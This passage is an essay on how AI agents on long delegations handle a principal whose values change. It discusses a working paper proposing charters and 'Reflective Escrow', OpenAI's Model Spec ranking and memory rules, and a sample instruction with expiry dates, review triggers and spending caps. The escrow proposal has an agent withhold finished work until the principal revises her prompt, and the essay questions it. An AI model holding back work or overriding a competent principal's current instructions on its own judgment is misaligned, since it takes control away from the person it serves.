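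Some commitments are valuable because they are firm. A laboratory might buy a microscope and hire a technician for someone who signs for three years, but offer only a borrowed bench to someone who can leave at any time. If the bench lowers Mara's score for going abroad from 90 to 60, the changeable booking scores 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66, even if withdrawing is free. The fixed booking scores 69, so it is better by the values she will then hold as well as by her original ones.

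Keeping the option to return can also stop people from settling. If Mara keeps her old flat for two years in case she wants it, she may put off learning the language and making friends, and then go home because she has few reasons to stay. An agent that always preferred the reversible choice would keep her in short leases and temporary jobs, which neither her earlier nor her later self asked for.

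### Siding with whoever is typing

Michael Schrage of the MIT Sloan School of Management thinks that agents favour a person's present self, though nobody decided that they should. *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, his working paper from August 2026, builds on a 1978 article in which the economist Thomas Schelling described a person's present and future selves as players in a game, each trying to outmanoeuvre the others. Schrage points out that a perfectly faithful agent can still serve the wrong self, because it sides by default with whichever one is writing the prompt. This problem differs from economists' usual worry, which is that an agent will put its own interests ahead of its principal's.

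Schrage's main example is a chief financial officer who clears 17 recommendations from her agents after midnight because she wants to go to bed. The self that set the company's priorities might have questioned several of those recommendations. In another example, the officer has told an agent to flag any supplier contract whose price rises more than 5% on renewal, but at 11 p.m. she orders it to push one through anyway. Schrage wants the agent to record the conflict and bring it to her attention, rather than obey or refuse.

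Schrage proposes two tools. The first is a charter that sets out what the agent may do, what it should question and when it must ask. The second is "Reflective Escrow", in which the agent completes a piece of work but withholds it until the principal submits a revised prompt. The revision must change an assumption, a success criterion, a constraint or a trade-off. He would reserve escrow for important conflicts and let most actions go ahead.

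Schrage is right about what happens when somebody is typing, but an agent on a long delegation works mostly when nobody is, and then it follows whoever wrote its files. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, gives an example from his own research. He had told an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work, and later forgot the rule. Much of the best material in his field then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and for months the tool filtered it out. He never saw an error message, and he noticed only because colleagues kept sending him papers that the tool should have found.

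Schrage's examples also involve tiredness more than lasting change. The officer will probably agree the next morning that she should have read the recommendations, but Mara may never again agree with her month-1 self. Schrage says that no self is superior to the others, and that a charter gets its authority from how the person wrote it. She should have reflected, committed herself explicitly, been at some distance from temptation, and been willing to be judged by the results. Mara can meet all of these conditions in month 14 once she is rested. By Schrage's standard, her new instruction then has as much authority as the old one, and it is more recent. His sample charter also expressly allows the principal to reverse earlier decisions.

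The escrow needs more care in a case like Mara's. It could be useful if she approved a five-year lease at two in the morning. But if she tells the agent to stop applying for overseas posts, it should stop without first requiring her to explain what changed, because she is a competent principal. She might be able to explain easily ("a good year is now one in which my child sees her grandmother every week"), or she might only know that she no longer wants to go.

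Schrage's approach is theoretical, and he reports no trial of either tool, but he suggests measurements, such as how often people accept an agent's first proposal. An officer who changes one recommendation in 17 accepts about 94% of them, though Schrage acknowledges that such a rate could reflect either justified trust or inattention. He also takes seriously the objection that constantly deliberating about which self to be could spoil much of what people enjoy. He would therefore keep the system for major decisions, which seems right for Mara too.

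### What developers tell their models

Published policy partly sets Schrage's "default". OpenAI's Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they must understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

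OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. So if Mara sent both of her instructions as a user, the agent should follow the one from month 14, even if the first told it to ignore the later one. Agency law leads to the same result because it lets her revoke the agent's authority.

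The outcome could depend on where a programmer stores Mara's month-1 instructions. In the 2025 version, an instruction takes its rank from the message that contains it. If an application copies her month-1 instructions into the developer's message, they formally outrank anything she types later. If the agent reads them from a file using a software tool, they have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. OpenAI also tells its models to follow the intent behind instructions, which should prevent the strangest results. Still, a company that sells long delegations ought to decide deliberately how stored instructions rank, and make sure that Mara's current instructions can replace them.

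The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on memory and context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises it for companies that use OpenAI's models. A model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and consider whether its information is out of date. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

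These rules favour Mara's earlier values unless she says they have changed. She explicitly told the agent to find her a post abroad. She has since turned down two conferences and asked about nurseries, but the agent can only infer from this that her values have changed. Because the agent must ask her before taking an expensive step, she can correct it as long as she is able to answer. If she is in intensive care, the old order still ranks above anything the agent has inferred, and the agent has to rely on more general guidance about caution and intent.

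In passages on users' longer-term interests that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also says its models should consider how a user might respond if she had more information or more time to think. A model may point out, for instance, that she could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under this rule, the agent may not turn down the contract in month 2 because it expects motherhood to change her mind, or sign in month 14 because it expects her to miss science once the child is at school.

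The email is an easy case, since its writer will probably be grateful the next morning. The same passage says that a harder choice may better serve the user's "deeper commitments", but in month 14 the agent can't assume that Mara's career is a deeper commitment than her child. Her case supports Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult ones.

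Two smaller rules also affect Mara. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a model should approach questions objectively by default, and shouldn't assume that someone wants a one-sided answer because it thinks they would like to hear one. If Mara asks what living abroad with a baby is like, the agent shouldn't give the cheerful answer that would have pleased her in month 1. Mowshowitz also notes that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and reporting side effects. The earlier Mara could therefore tell the agent not to bother her with warnings, and the later Mara might discover the consequences only when she tried to go home.

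Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests. That is a good reason not to exploit a tired parent's impatience, but it doesn't settle whether Mara would flourish more in the laboratory or near her mother.

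Models don't always follow these documents. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In tests that predate the October revision, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time overall and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover model behaviour in general, so they don't show how often a model would correctly handle a conflict between a principal's values in month 1 and month 14. A principal who cares how such a conflict is resolved should say so in her own instructions, including which values should govern.

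### What a long instruction should contain

A good instruction for a long delegation gives its purpose as well as the order. Illingworth's rule failed because it contained only an order. If he had written "bring me the most useful work in my field, which for now means peer-reviewed papers", a capable agent might have noticed that bringing only peer-reviewed papers no longer served that purpose. The instruction also needs other provisions for detecting a change in the purpose itself.

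An expiry date is the simplest of these, because it forces the principal to reread what she wrote. It should end the agent's power to make new commitments but not its power to maintain existing ones. If Mara's instruction expired while she was in hospital and the agent stopped paying her rent, she could lose her home.

As with an advance directive, the principal should also list events that trigger a review and name someone to consult when she can't be reached. She should limit what the agent may do irreversibly, both at each step and in total, and explain how she can pause or end the delegation. Mara's instruction might read:

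> 1. Find me a research post abroad. I want to work with the best groups in my field, and I'd like some distance from my family.
> 2. This lasts 12 months. After that, keep up my existing commitments, but make no new ones until I renew it.
> 3. Check the plan with me if I become pregnant, fall seriously ill or lose someone close to me, or if I turn down three things in a month that I'd normally accept.
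> 4. Get my approval before doing anything that would cost more than £1,500 to undo. Warn me before the cost of undoing everything passes £6,000.
> 5. If you can't reach me before a deadline, spend up to £1,000 on extending it. If that won't work, ask my friend Priya, who can decide only until I'm able to. If she doesn't answer either, don't sign anything that binds me for more than three months.
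> 6. I can pause or end this at any time without giving a reason. If I do, stop making new commitments immediately. Before you give up anything I couldn't get back, tell me what I'd lose and ask me to confirm.

The last item distinguishes stopping from cancelling. If Mara writes "forget the whole thing" after a bad night, the agent can immediately stop sending applications with very little lost. Withdrawing from a post she has already won is as irreversible as signing for one, so it needs the same check. If she confirms, the agent should withdraw.

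This instruction would have given the agent several chances to avoid the crisis in month 14. Mara's pregnancy would have triggered a check around month 6, and the document would have come up for renewal in month 12, about two months before the birth. If both offers then expired while she was in intensive care, the agent could pay up to £1,000 for the three-month extension. If it cost more, the agent would ask Priya, who might choose wrongly, but Mara would have picked her to make the decision.

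The instruction still has gaps. Mara listed the events she could imagine, and a religious conversion isn't among them. The clause about three refusals might catch a conversion, but a busy month could also trigger it. She could add more triggers, but each would bring more questions, and a longer document is harder to keep up to date. Illingworth mentions an Anthropic report in which two AI models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. The models may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that shorter records work better. But Mara is much more likely to reread six items, which takes two minutes, than sixty.
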